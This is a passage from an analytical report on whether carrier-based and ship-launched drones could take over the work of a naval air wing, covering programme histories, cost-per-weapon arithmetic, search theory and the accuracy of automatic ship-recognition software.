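Shield AI, which makes the V-BAT, is developing a vertical-take-off stealth jet called the X-BAT. Its launcher would fit on a trailer, which makes the X-BAT the design best suited to a small command ship. According to Trevithick, the company is aiming for a maximum range of 2,000 nautical miles. A drone that has to return to the ship it left can fly out less than half that distance, so the X-BAT would fall short of the Navy's 1,000 miles unless it released a long-range missile. Trevithick notes that it could also launch from a forward ship and land on a carrier farther back, which would work but would still require a carrier.

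Rockets are the other way to do without a runway. The XQ-58 Valkyrie, a jet drone made by Kratos, can take off from a static launcher with a rocket booster, and early versions came down by parachute. The version for the Marines will need a runway to land on. In late 1969 the Navy used rockets to launch reconnaissance drones 28 times from a ramp on USS Ranger, off North Vietnam. The drones brought back pictures, but EurAsian Times reports that the Navy found the rocket launches too disruptive to normal flying and dropped the idea until it could use a catapult. The disruption would matter less on a ship with no crewed aircraft.

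### The X-47B

The best demonstration of a heavy drone on a carrier is now 13 years old. Northrop Grumman built two X-47Bs for the Navy, stealthy, tailless jets that each had room inside for two 2,000-pound weapons. According to NAVAIR, the Navy command that buys its aircraft, the first flew in February 2011 and used a catapult on land in November 2012. In May 2013 one launched from USS George H.W. Bush. On 10 July it landed on the same ship, under way off Virginia, and caught an arresting wire (Northrop Grumman, 2013).

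The X-47B landed twice that day. On a third approach it detected a fault in one of its navigation computers and flew to an airfield ashore instead. Diverting was sensible, but in the middle of the Pacific there may be no airfield to go to. The X-47B later refuelled from a tanker in flight. It never flew a combat mission, and a trial with two aircraft was a much smaller operation than the hundred sorties a day that the Lincoln managed.

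The Navy planned to follow it with an operational aircraft called UCLASS, for Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike. One version of the requirements had a strike radius of up to 2,000 nautical miles, twice what the Navy asks for today. But the Pentagon could not settle whether the aircraft should mainly watch or mainly attack, and *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System*, a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, says this dispute delayed the programme. The Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015) traces how the requirements became less demanding. In 2016 the Navy dropped the combat role and asked for a tanker.

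Accounts differ on why the X-47B program ended. The watchdog group POGO (2018) says the Pentagon ended it for lack of money after spending $1.4 billion, and reports that two former officials called this "strategic malpractice". Trevithick thinks the reasons are still not entirely clear. None of these sources says the drone failed its carrier trials. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence against carrier drones as a technology, and somewhat stronger evidence that the Navy struggles to decide what it wants from them.

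### The MQ-25

The tanker became the MQ-25 Stingray, which Boeing has been developing since 2018. It should deliver at least 14,000 pounds of fuel 500 nautical miles from the carrier. That is about what a Super Hornet carries as a tanker, according to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026), and less than the Navy's older tankers could deliver. The MQ-25 will allow Super Hornets to return from refueling to combat missions, and it will also do some surveillance.

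A Boeing demonstrator called T1 flew in 2019. In 2021, flying from an airfield, it became the first drone to refuel another aircraft in flight. T1 went aboard the George H.W. Bush in late 2021, but the crew only practised moving it around the deck, according to Defense Daily's *MQ-25 Boards CVN-77 For Non-Flight Tests*.

The first MQ-25 of the newer design flew on 25 April 2026, and the U.S. Navy approved limited production only 24 days later. Before that flight, the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, wrote in *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* that there was too little data to judge whether the aircraft would work, keep working or survive. It would not accept flights by the earlier T1 as a substitute, because T1 had a different internal structure, fuel system and communications, and Boeing had flown it from its own ground station instead of the one the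 Navy will use. The office wanted an assessment that included flights from a carrier. Such an assessment normally comes before a production decision.

In October the Navy took a step towards those flights when it used a satellite link to control an MQ-25 in Illinois from the control room aboard USS Ronald Reagan, at sea in the Pacific more than 2,100 miles away. The Navy's announcement, carried in Seapower Magazine's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026), describes the aircraft as "located at Boeing's facility" and never mentions a flight. The test therefore falls short of the programme manager's claim that it "proves that the Carrier Air Wing of tomorrow is a reality today". A working satellite link is still useful, since a command ship would need one, but a peacetime test is little evidence that the link would work under jamming.

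By late 2026 the newer design, the MQ-25, had still not flown from a ship. A second airframe left Boeing's St. Louis plant in October for final assembly in nearby Illinois, according to Satam (2026), in *Boeing Moves Second MQ-25A Stingray Airframe to Illinois for Final Assembly*. In November, Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reported that Boeing and the Navy were preparing to send the aircraft to a carrier. Boeing's next trials cover precision landing and flying in the airspace around a carrier, and Shephard's *US Navy’s MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests* gives 2029 as the expected date of the first production deliveries.

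Defense One (2026) reports from Navy budget documents that the date for entering service has slipped from 2024 to 2026, then to 2027, and now to February 2029. The Pentagon blames technical problems in production, changes to the schedule and a strike. An unarmed drone doing one of the air wing's simplest jobs will therefore have taken more than ten years to go from contract to service. Later drones could take less time, since Boeing's troubles may not be typical and the Navy can reuse the control rooms and procedures it had to build for this one. Even so, the delays give some reason to doubt forecasts that combat drones will fill carrier decks within a few years.

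### The Navy's combat drone

The Navy's request for a collaborative combat aircraft, dated 31 August 2026, calls for a much bigger aircraft than the cheap wingman the name suggests. It must carry four weapons of up to 2,500 pounds each under its wings, or up to 10,000 pounds in total. By comparison, a very heavily loaded Super Hornet carries about 17,000 pounds, and the Air Force's first two drones of this kind will probably carry a pair of air-to-air missiles. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Navy Sounds Like It Now Wants The Air Combat Drone*, conclude that the Navy is again asking for roughly the aircraft it gave up with the X-47B.

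The drone must stay on station for at least 30 minutes, survive in heavily defended airspace and work without constant supervision from a crewed aircraft. The request gives no range, but it allows the drone to take up as much deck space as an existing fighter such as the Super Hornet, which is what the range equation would predict for that payload. A drone that size saves no deck space and needs a catapult and arresting wires, which rules out every small command ship described so far except Shugart's 40,000-ton carrier. That carrier would need wires in addition to its catapults.

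The Navy wants a first flight within two years of a contract and carrier certification within three. DefenseScoop's *Navy kicks off search for first increment of CCA drones* specifies that the certification would be on land. If the Navy signed a contract early in 2027 and the program stayed on schedule, a prototype would pass its tests ashore by early 2030 but might still not have landed on a ship.

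### Three ships for drones

Other navies have started with the ship instead. Turkey meant to fly F-35Bs from the Anadolu, an amphibious assault ship, until the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme in 2019. It then turned to drones. China designed the Type 076, another amphibious ship, with a catapult from the outset. Portugal's D. João II is a much smaller vessel for drones, ocean research and disaster relief, built by the Dutch company Damen. (Iran has converted a container ship, the Shahid Bagheri, for the same purpose.)

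| | Anadolu | Type 076 (Sichuan) | D. João II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | About 27,000 tons | More than 40,000 tons | About 7,000 tons |
| Launch | Ski-jump | Electromagnetic catapult | Rolling take-off from a 94-metre deck, or vertical |
| Recovery | Rolling landing with brakes | Arresting wires | Rolling or vertical landing |
| Drones | Bayraktar TB3; the jet-powered Kızılelma later | Probably a naval version of the GJ-11 stealth jet | Light surveillance drones |
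| Flight record | TB3 take-offs and landings since November 2024; weapon firings in 2025 | Sea trials began in November 2025, with no drone launch yet shown | Delivery due in the second half of 2026, so hardly any |

The Anadolu is the best-supported example. The TB3, a propeller drone with folding wings that weighs about one and a half tons at take-off, launches from and lands on the ship without a catapult or arresting wires. In 2023 the British carrier Prince of Wales launched and landed a heavier propeller drone, the American Mojave, the same way. So drones of this kind can fly from a flat deck much smaller than an American carrier's.

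A TB3 can carry about 280 kilograms, or 620 pounds, so matching the Truman's 124,000-pound strike in Somalia would take 200 of them. Turkish officials have talked of putting 30 to 50 on the Anadolu. The Kızılelma is designed to carry about 1,500 kilograms, which would narrow the gap. But at the end of 2025 it had flown only from land, and at more than six tons it is far harder than a TB3 to stop on a deck without arresting wires.

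The Type 076 is the closest existing ship to the CVQ that Shugart proposed, with about the same displacement and the same method of launch. Newdick and Rogoway describe the GJ-11 as very mature and adapted for ships, and its specifications look much like what the US Navy wants. If China can operate a squadron of them from the Sichuan at a steady rate, the case for a mid-sized drone carrier will be much stronger. But the Type 076 is still a large ship, at more than 40,000 tons, and it also has to carry marines and landing craft, which leaves less room for aircraft than its displacement suggests.

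D. João II is the ship that fits the phrase "small crewed command ship". It has a crew of about 50 and cost roughly €130 million, around a hundredth of the price of the Ford. Portugal wants it for watching a very large area of ocean, which it may do very well, but nobody has proposed using it for bombing missions.

### Which missions drones have done

The table sorts the eight missions in the Navy's July request by what drones have done in trials or war, and by where they took off.

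| Mission | Done from a ship? | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Surface warfare | Yes, in exercises | A TB3 from the Anadolu hit a target at sea with a small guided weapon in 2025 |
| Strike warfare | Yes, but one-way | Radio-controlled Hellcats from USS Boxer attacked targets in North Korea in 1952 |
| Anti-submarine warfare | Partly | Drone helicopters carried torpedoes from US destroyers in the 1960s; drones have searched for submarines only from land |
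| Air warfare | Only from land | A Kızılelma shot down a jet-powered target drone in November 2025 |
| Electronic warfare | Only from land, on a small scale | Russian Orlan-10 drones have jammed mobile phone networks |
| Surveillance and targeting | Yes, for decades | The Ranger's drones in 1969, and many types since |
| Mobility (refuelling) | Only from land | The MQ-25 demonstrator refuelled three types of Navy aircraft in 2021 |
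| Logistics | Yes, for light loads | A drone carried supplies from the carrier Prince of Wales to a British destroyer in 2025 |

Five of the eight rows contain at least a partial yes, but only surveillance has become routine. The TB3's weapons weigh tens of pounds, enough to wreck a small boat or a radar. A destroyer would probably survive several of them, and it would have a good chance of shooting down a propeller drone before the drone came within range.

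The US Navy launched strike drones from a carrier as early as the Korean War. It packed six old Hellcat fighters with explosives and launched them from the Boxer, and crewed aircraft followed behind, steering them by a television picture. The results were mixed. The Hellcats were in effect one-way attack drones, and the Navy has lately returned to the idea with LUCAS, a cheap drone similar to the Shahed. In December 2025 it launched one from USS Santa Barbara, a littoral combat ship. For 40 days, the Lincoln's Super Hornets mostly flew from the ship, dropped heavy bombs on defended targets ashore, landed back aboard and went out again the next day. No navy has shown in a trial that a reusable drone can do this.

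Anti-submarine work has the most discouraging history. The DASH drone helicopter of the 1960s let a destroyer drop a torpedo on a submarine well beyond the range of the ship's own weapons, but it relied on the ship's sonar to find the target. The Navy bought more than 700 of them and lost over half, largely in accidents. Electronics have improved greatly since then, so that loss rate is unlikely to recur, but DASH shows that operating at sea can destroy much of a drone fleet even without enemy action. MQ-9B drones flying from land have since dropped sonobuoys, which are floating microphones that listen for submarines. No ship-based drone yet combines the search and the torpedo.

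The air warfare result is recent and fairly strong. An Australian-built Ghost Bat also destroyed a target drone with a missile in December 2025. Both drones took off from runways. Adapting them to a ship would mostly mean making them able to handle catapult launches, arrested landings and salt water, which the X-47B has shown to be possible. The targets didn't shoot back, so the tests don't show whether software can win a fight against a competent pilot.

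For electronic warfare, the obstacle is electrical power. The Growler is a large twin-engine jet that carries heavy jamming pods, and a drone of one or two tons can't generate nearly as much power. The drone might partly compensate by flying closer to its target, since it has no crew to put at risk. The Orlan-10, a land-based drone, can block phone calls, but this is far short of the Growler's ability to blind an air defence radar. Of the eight missions, this is the one where the record of land-based drones gives the least reason to think drones could replace crewed aircraft.

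Early warning is not on the Navy's list, but it would rank last. Several countries have put radars on drones, and in 2025 General Atomics and Saab announced an early warning radar for the MQ-9B. No one has demonstrated a drone that can both run the radar and control other aircraft, as the Hawkeye does, even when flying from land.

### What each delivered weapon costs

Even if a drone can do the job, the force has to be able to afford the losses. For a reusable drone, the cost of each weapon delivered is

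$$C = w + \frac{r + pP}{n}$$

where $w$ is the price of the weapon, $r$ the running cost of a sortie, $p$ the chance of losing the drone on that sortie, $P$ its price and $n$ the number of weapons it carries.

A hypothetical $20 million drone carries two $100,000 weapons and costs $50,000 a sortie to run. If one drone in a hundred fails to return, drone losses average $200,000 a sortie. Adding the running cost and dividing by two gives $125,000 per weapon, so each delivered weapon costs $225,000 including its own price. If one in ten fails to return, that cost rises to about $1.1 million, nearly all of it from lost drones.

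If a one-way drone costs $50,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of reaching its target, a hit takes five drones on average and costs $250,000.

On these numbers, the reusable drone is cheaper only while its losses stay below 1.25 per cent a sortie. The comparison also slightly favours the reusable drone, because it assumes that every weapon released hits. If only 80 per cent did, the reusable drone's cost per hit at 1 per cent losses would be $281,000, and the one-way drone would be cheaper. But the one-way drone usually has a much smaller warhead. If the reusable drone dropped 500-pound bombs, each hit would deliver more than four times the weight of a Shahed's warhead. The extra weight hardly matters against a radar or a parked aircraft, but it matters a great deal against a bridge, a bunker or a large warship.

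The assumed share of one-way drones that get through matters just as much. A hit would cost $100,000 if the defenders stopped half of them and $1 million if they stopped 95 per cent.

Quantities may be a bigger problem than money for a small ship. Suppose the force had to match the Lincoln's 40 weapons a day for 40 days:

| | Sorties or launches | Drones used up | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable, 1% losses | 800 | 8 | $360 million |
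| Reusable, 10% losses | 800 | 80 | $1.8 billion |
| One-way, 20% arrive | 8,000 | 8,000 | $400 million |

A carrier or a Type 076 could replace the eight drones in the first row without much trouble. The eighty in the second row are more aircraft than a whole carrier holds. The third row costs little more than the first but means launching 200 drones a day. At the Shahed's weight of about 440 pounds, some 40 tons of drones would have to be brought out to the ship daily. The main advantage of one-way drones is that the ship needs no arresting wires, landing area or repair shop, so a container ship or a barge would do. It would soon run out of drones, though.

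### What real drones cost

The Navy's target price for its combat drone is $30 million, about a third of the price of an F-35. In 2024 the target was $15 million, because the Navy wanted a drone cheap enough to lose. Newdick and Rogoway think the increase means the Navy will pay for more payload, range and stealth.

If the drone cost $30 million and carried four weapons, with the other numbers in the formula unchanged, each delivered weapon would cost about $188,000 at 1 per cent losses and $863,000 at 10 per cent. Both figures are lower than those for the $20 million drone, because the bigger load more than makes up for the higher price. If the drone cost $60 million, each delivered weapon would cost $1.6 million at 10 per cent losses.

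Cheap weapons make sense only if the drone can get close to the target. Against a well-defended fleet, it would more likely carry a long-range anti-ship missile such as the American LRASM, which costs around $3 million. The missile would then account for most of the cost, so raising drone losses from 1 to 10 per cent would increase the cost of each delivered missile by only about a fifth, from $3.1 million to $3.8 million. This weakens the argument for very cheap drones in the war that worries the Navy most, although a drone that keeps its distance should also suffer fewer losses.

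LUCAS costs about $35,000, so with the same 20 per cent chance of arriving, each hit would cost about $175,000. Published estimates for the Shahed mostly run from $20,000 to $50,000, but those prices are for a drone launched from a truck and exclude the ship that would have to bring it within range.

The Pentagon puts the whole MQ-25 programme at $19.4 billion for 76 aircraft, or $255.8 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO's figure, which excludes military construction, is $218 million each. Both figures include development, so replacing a lost aircraft would cost less. Spreading development over only 76 aircraft would make any design look expensive. The $30 million for the combat drone, by contrast, is a target for the aircraft alone, set before anyone has built one. GAO also found that the Navy had lacked data on what an MQ-25 costs to build, because Boeing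 is developing it under a fixed-price contract.

Drones should save money in peacetime. Navy pilots fly constantly to keep up their skills, and the ability to land on a carrier at night fades quickly. Software doesn't need the practice, so a navy could leave many of its drones in storage and buy less fuel and fewer spare parts. Deck crews and controllers would still have to train with real aircraft. The MQ-25 has not yet produced these savings. The Pentagon's latest estimate of its operating cost is higher than the previous one, partly because planners have revised their figures for people and fuel.

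## Finding and identifying ships at sea

The costs above assume that the drones already have their targets' locations. That is reasonable for a bridge, which analysts can study for years. A warship moves, can turn off its radar and often sails among merchant ships, so much of an air wing's work against a navy is finding and identifying ships.

### The kill chain against a moving ship

Planners usually divide the kill chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

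| Step | What it takes against a ship | Who does it from a carrier now | What a drone force would need instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Detecting something that may be the target | Hawkeyes, MH-60R helicopters and fighters, often following up satellite reports | Many drones with radars or cameras, or reports from outside |
| Fix | Working out where it is and what it is | Aircrew, who compare its radar echo, transmissions, movements and appearance | Recognition software, with more than one kind of sensor |
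| Track | Keeping its position current until the weapons arrive | Hawkeyes, and aircraft that shadow the ship | Drones that relieve one another, with a link home |
| Target | Choosing the ship and the weapons, and approving the attack | A commander and staff, advised by the aircrew | Much the same people, relying on what the drones send back |
| Engage | Delivering the weapons and correcting their course | Fighters and Growlers | Missiles or strike drones, and a relay high enough to reach them |
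| Assess | Finding out whether the ship can still fight | Aircraft that stay near the target | A drone that survives near the target |

One failed step can spoil the attack. If six steps each worked nine times out of ten, independently of one another, all six would work only 53 per cent of the time. The attacker also relies on signs such as the ship's outline, heat, noise, transmissions or place in a formation. The ship's crew can hide or change much of this, as Mosier points out in *Breaking the Anti-Ship Missile Kill Chain*.

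Aircraft are good at the early steps because they are fast and can change height. They can dive below the ship's horizon, where its radar can't detect them. Filipoff writes in *Fighting DMO, Pt. 7* that a warship's radar transmissions travel farther than the missiles they guide, so an aircraft can detect them from outside missile range. If the aircraft shadows the ship from different directions, the ship's crew may switch on more equipment to watch it. Each transmission helps the aircrew locate the ship, work out its type and tell it from a decoy.

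Finding and identifying ships takes speed, height and range, but not necessarily a pilot. A slow propeller drone could not dive out of danger quickly, but its owner could accept losing it. A ship that shot it down would also more or less reveal its identity.

A subsonic missile needs about two hours to fly 1,000 miles, and its seeker can detect targets only a short way ahead. Filipoff wants aircraft to redirect such missiles in flight if the target moves or turns out to be a decoy. The aircraft would then watch the attack, because otherwise a commander may not know whether the missiles sank the ship or its defences stopped them all, and so whether to fire again.

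Sometimes the aim is to stop a ship without sinking it. According to Janes, a Super Hornet from USS George H.W. Bush fired precision munitions into the smokestacks of two tankers breaking the US blockade of Iran on 8 May 2026, disabling both. A remotely controlled drone could probably do the same while its link held, but an autonomous weapon would have to identify the right ship and the right part of it.

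The air wing gets a lot of help finding and identifying ships. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Command Aircraft E-2D Hawkeye Central to Air Operations* reports that Hawkeyes took part in every major strike and air defence cycle from the Lincoln in March 2026. The work started long before the aircraft took off. *How to Lose a Navy in 10 Days*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes intelligence analysts refining target files on Iran that had taken years to build. A small command ship could use those files as well as a carrier can, as long as it stayed in contact with the analysts.

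### How a position report ages

A sighting starts going out of date at once. If a ship can make $u$ knots and nobody has seen it for $t$ hours, it may be anywhere in a circle of area

$$A = \pi (ut)^2$$

For a 30-knot ship, that is about 2,830 square nautical miles after one hour and 11,300 after two. Doubling the delay quadruples the area.

A fast weapon reduces the problem. Warships are no faster than they were 80 years ago, but missiles and aircraft are much faster, so CIMSEC (2024), a naval affairs forum, observes that a position report now stays useful for longer. Slow drones lose that advantage. On the 1,000-mile flights compared earlier, the circle of possible ship positions would grow to about 14,000 square nautical miles before the jet drone arrived, and to about 181,000 before the propeller drone did.

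Delays in a command post enlarge the circle in the same way. The US military's Maven software uses AI to analyse imagery, and Breaking Defense (2025) reports that it helped one targeting cell in an exercise go from sensing to engagement in minutes instead of hours. If that meant ten minutes instead of two hours, the circle would shrink from 11,300 square nautical miles to about 80. The claim comes from the head of the agency that runs the software, and an exercise does not expose the network to a real attack. Still, cutting two hours to one would shrink the circle by three quarters, as much as doubling a drone's speed would on a two-hour flight.

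Knowing the ship's course helps even more. If the ship stays within 30 degrees of its last reported course for an hour, at 25 to 30 knots, the area to search is only about 144 square nautical miles. One sharp turn can make this estimate wrong, so it is safest to keep the ship in sight continuously.

Watching ships continuously takes a lot of aircraft. A drone with 16 hours' endurance, flying at 125 knots to a target 500 nautical miles away, spends four hours going out and four coming back. It can watch for the other eight, so the force must keep two drones in the air for each ship it tracks, or ten for five ships, with more on deck for refuelling and repair. If the drones watch only now and then, software has to match each report to the right ship. *Maritime Vessel Tracking* (2025) tested software for this job and reports a "posit accuracy" of 0.53, against 0.44 for the baseline. This is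 an improvement, but still far from accurate enough for a commander to fire on the resulting track.

### Searching the circle

Once the ship is lost, somebody has to search for it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains the standard formula for a random search, which comes from the work of the mathematician Bernard Koopman:

$$P = 1 - e^{-Wvt/A}$$

Here $P$ is the chance of finding the ship, $v$ is now the drone's speed, $t$ is how long it searches and $A$ is the area. $W$ is the sweep width, the width of the strip of sea in which the drone can detect a ship as it flies. The formula comes from treating the drone's path as many short pieces scattered at random over the area. Each piece has a small chance of crossing the ship's position, and multiplying the chances that each one misses gives the exponential term.

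A drone that detects everything within ten nautical miles on either side has a sweep width of 20 nautical miles. At 150 knots it sweeps 3,000 square nautical miles in an hour, slightly more than the 2,830 in the first circle. If it follows a random path, its chance of finding the ship is only about 0.65, because it covers some of the water twice and misses some. Four drones would have a chance of about 0.99.

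An organised search finds its target more often than a random one. When the area swept equals the area to be searched, a random search succeeds 63 per cent of the time. For evenly spaced parallel tracks, the Coast Guard gives 79 per cent under a common model of visual detection and 100 per cent with a perfect sensor. Coordination therefore helps most when drones are scarce, and would add hardly anything with four drones in this circle.

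The formula assumes that the ship keeps still. If the circle goes on growing, and the search runs from $t_1$ to $t_2$ hours after the last sighting, the same reasoning gives

$$P = 1 - \exp\left[-\frac{Wv}{\pi u^2}\left(\frac{1}{t_1} - \frac{1}{t_2}\right)\right]$$

This changes the results a good deal:

| One-hour search | One drone | Four drones |
|---|---|---|
| Circle fixed at its size after one hour | 65% | 99% |
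| Circle still growing, search starts after one hour | 41% | 88% |
| The same, with bad weather halving the sweep width | 23% | 65% |
| Circle still growing, good weather, search starts after two hours | 16% | 51% |

A single drone that starts searching an hour after a ship disappears has at most a 65 per cent chance of finding it, however long it searches, because the circle in which the ship could be grows faster than the drone can sweep it. Having a drone nearby when the ship disappears would help more than sending several later.

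Even the second formula doesn't account for a crew that steers away from the searchers or shoots them down, or for the time needed to inspect other ships. If 20 merchant ships are in the circle and a drone spends five minutes inspecting each, the inspections alone take 100 minutes.

A Hawkeye hardly needs a search pattern here, because the first circle is about 60 nautical miles across and the aircraft's radar could cover all of it at once. Its crew would then have many contacts to sort. The Coast Guard treats detecting an object and recognising it as separate problems, citing the International Ice Patrol, whose radar picks up both ships and icebergs. The operators tell them apart by working out each object's course and speed, but that method can't distinguish a frigate from a freighter going the same way at the same speed.

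### Recognising what the sensor has found

Automatic target recognition software classifies the objects a sensor detects. Engineers train it on labelled examples, and it then scores each new image against the types in those examples. It tends to work well on images similar to those examples and much less well on others.

In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) tested how well six image models could sort ships into cargo vessels, tankers and fishing boats. The pictures came from radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. Each ship type counted equally towards the score, so guessing would score 33 per cent. The best model scored 73 per cent on pictures with a resolution of about 1.5 metres and 53 per cent at about 20 metres.

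Then they trained the models on one satellite's pictures and tested them on the other's. The best score in either direction was 46 per cent, and several models did no better than guessing. One of these still had an overall accuracy of 64 per cent, because it labelled almost every ship a cargo vessel and most of the ships were.

A navy could probably do better than this, because Awais and colleagues trained only a small classifier on top of each model, and a navy can collect its own pictures with the sensors it will use in war. But it would also have to make harder distinctions than those between cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. A frigate and a small container ship can both be about 140 metres long, and Iran's drone carrier, the Shahid Bagheri, is a converted container ship.

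Unfamiliar ships cause a different kind of error. Software trained on three types of ship will usually label a fourth type as one of those three. Awais and colleagues left one type out of the training and tested whether measures of the software's uncertainty would single it out. On their scale, 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The best measure reached 88 for tankers in the sharper pictures but only 58 for cargo vessels in the coarser ones. So the software might well mislabel an enemy's newest warship, or a good decoy, with confidence.

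*A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (2025) lists scarce and unbalanced training data among the field's main problems. Pictures of enemy warships are bound to be scarcer than pictures of tankers, but the shortage may matter less than it seems. In *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025), cutting the training pictures from 100 to 40 per type lowered accuracy on five types of ship only from 78 to 72 per cent, while changing satellites lowered it far more.

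Changing the viewing angle can similarly reduce recognition accuracy. The best figures, from *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), are for land vehicles. Software trained on radar pictures from one downward angle recognised about 88 per cent of vehicles at that angle and 58 per cent when the angle changed by 15 degrees. These numbers may not carry over to ships, but a drone's downward angle to a ship also changes whenever the drone climbs or comes closer.

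Several looks at a ship can make up for much of this. Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026), in *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, used a simpler kind of radar data, a single line of echoes showing where along its length a ship reflects most strongly. On the more reliable of their two sets of ships, which had 93 vessels, software identified the individual vessel correctly 74 per cent of the time from one look. With several looks and an estimate of the viewing angle from the ship's movements, it was right about 90 per cent of the time. In the recognition research, this is the best evidence for a swarm, because several drones can look from several sides at once. However, the software already had examples of all 93 ships, and the looks did not come from one continuous pass.

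Cameras have trouble with distance and darkness. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 contest in which teams had to find vessels and navigation marks in thermal images. The winner scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 means finding everything without false alarms, and took about 100 seconds per image. The third-placed team scored 0.81 while processing more than one image a second on an ordinary graphics card, which suggests that the main obstacle is the small size of the objects rather than computing power. Nearly two thirds of the objects were less than 32 pixels across, and all the teams did worst on the small ones. A drone can fly closer to get a larger image, but that brings it closer to the ship's guns and missiles.

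Results can also vary a great deal within one war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose model on military vehicles in three videos from Ukraine. It was right 81 per cent of the time in the first, 45 per cent in the second and 88 per cent in the third, depending on video quality. Nobody had trained the model for this task, so specialised software should do better, but a commander would still want to know beforehand how accurate it would be that day.

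*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the American technology policy group SCSP, is more optimistic. It argues that computer vision for tracking vessels and other objects is mature and that US agencies are slow to adopt it. But it mainly discusses software that helps intelligence analysts with imagery. An analyst can check a doubtful result, while a drone 500 miles from its command ship may have to operate without anyone to check its results.

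Companies are already putting recognition software on uncrewed boats. Naval News' *MARTAC USVs Gain Real-Time Machine Vision from SEA.AI* (2026) describes cameras that classify contacts on board, so nobody has to watch the video. *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Bahtic, 2026) describes a trial in which a fast boat identified a simulated threat by itself and chased it. In the firing test, a person identified the target and approved the attack before the software aimed the gun. BAE says the software hit from about a kilometre, while a former Royal Marine had to get within about 500 metres for similar results. If that is typical, software may aim better than people well before anyone trusts it to choose the target.

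### Five warships among 500 ships

Even excellent software can produce more false alarms than correct detections when enemy warships are rare. Suppose an area contains 500 ships, five of which are enemy warships, and the software correctly flags 95 per cent of the warships and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other ships. These rates are generous given the results above. The software will flag about five warships (0.95 × 5 = 4.75) and about ten other ships (0.02 × 495 = 9.9), so about two out of three flags will be wrong.

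Improving detection wouldn't help, since the software already finds nearly all the warships. To make nine flags in ten correct, its designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The alternative is to change what the software has to sort:

| Situation | Warships flagged | Harmless ships flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 warships among 500 ships | 4.75 | 9.9 | 32% |
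| The same, after ruling out 450 merchant ships by their radio identification | 4.75 | 0.9 | 84% |
| The original 500, with a second, independent check of every flag | 4.5 | 0.2 | 96% |
| 50 warships among 100 ships | 47.5 | 1 | 98% |

The second row relies on the Automatic Identification System, a radio signal that most large merchant ships use to broadcast their name and position. It is a very good filter in peacetime. In a war, merchant crews may turn it off for safety, and a warship can broadcast a false name, so the filter would remove the ship the drones were looking for.

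The third row applies only if the checks are independent. If a freighter looks like a frigate to one radar drone, it will probably look like a frigate to the next, so a second check with the same sensor might remove few of the errors. A camera, or a receiver that listens for military radars, is more likely to catch them. Aircrew routinely make this kind of check by flying over to look. A swarm would have to carry several kinds of sensor and get some of them close to every suspect ship.

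Misidentifying ships causes delay and can also waste missiles. A missile fired at a freighter is no longer available for the salvo against the real target. The attacker also has a legal duty to check what it is shooting at.

Drones can find and identify ships more easily in some waters than in others, so people can disagree about drones and both be right. In an article on hedge forces, the Hudson Institute argues that today's drones have enough automation to find and attack slow troop transports in narrow areas off Taiwan, with no advances in AI or sensors and no human help beyond setting the rules of engagement. If civilian ships had left in time, as this argument requires, most ships in those waters during an invasion might well belong to the invader. The drones would also have a small area to search, and transports can't go far in an hour. Drones searching the open Pacific would have none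 of these advantages. Hudson's argument therefore supports a drone force for the Taiwan Strait much better than it supports one that could take over an air wing's work anywhere in the world.

### Sensors the command ship does not carry

Like today's destroyers, a command ship can't see far over the horizon with its own radar, so its long-range missiles depend on sensors elsewhere. The Hudson Institute's *If You Can't See 'Em, You Can't Shoot 'Em* concludes that the US fleet is getting longer-range weapons without the means to identify and hit targets at those ranges in most situations. A drone force would probably rely even more on outside sensors because it would lack the Hawkeye radar plane, which fills part of that gap.

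The United States and its allies have plenty of sensors in the western Pacific besides those on carriers. The Maritime Executive's *Maritime Surveillance Would Be Key to an Indo-Pacific Conflict* lists over-the-horizon radars, radio listening posts, P-8 patrol aircraft, hundreds of satellites and the MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone. According to the article, these sensors should be able to track individual ships and quickly produce coordinates for strikes if China did not interfere. The Triton needs a long runway ashore, but it is good evidence that an aircraft can watch a large area of ocean without a pilot on board.

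Satellites cover a huge area, but objects in their images are often hard to make out. The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* includes an estimate that an object of interest may fill only 0.02 per cent of a satellite's view. By comparison, a traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the camera's view at an automated passport gate.

Satellite reports can also arrive late. A satellite in low orbit soon passes out of sight of a ship, and another may not follow for some time. Kresse, Pilikos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lightweight CNNs for Embedded SAR Ship Target Detection and Classification* that operators normally have to send all the raw radar data to the ground, turn it into an image and then analyse it. They showed that a small neural network could find ships in the raw data on a chip suitable for a satellite, which would save much of that time.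 They tested identification by distinguishing ships from windmills, so for now the satellite could quickly detect a ship but could hardly identify its type.

Connecting all these sensors takes a large organisation. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command describes a two-day live-fire exercise in 2026 in which a Marine regiment coordinated surveillance platforms from several countries, along with aircraft, ships and land-based weapons, to attack targets at sea. The participants had planned the exercise in advance, and no enemy was jamming their radios or shooting at the sensors.

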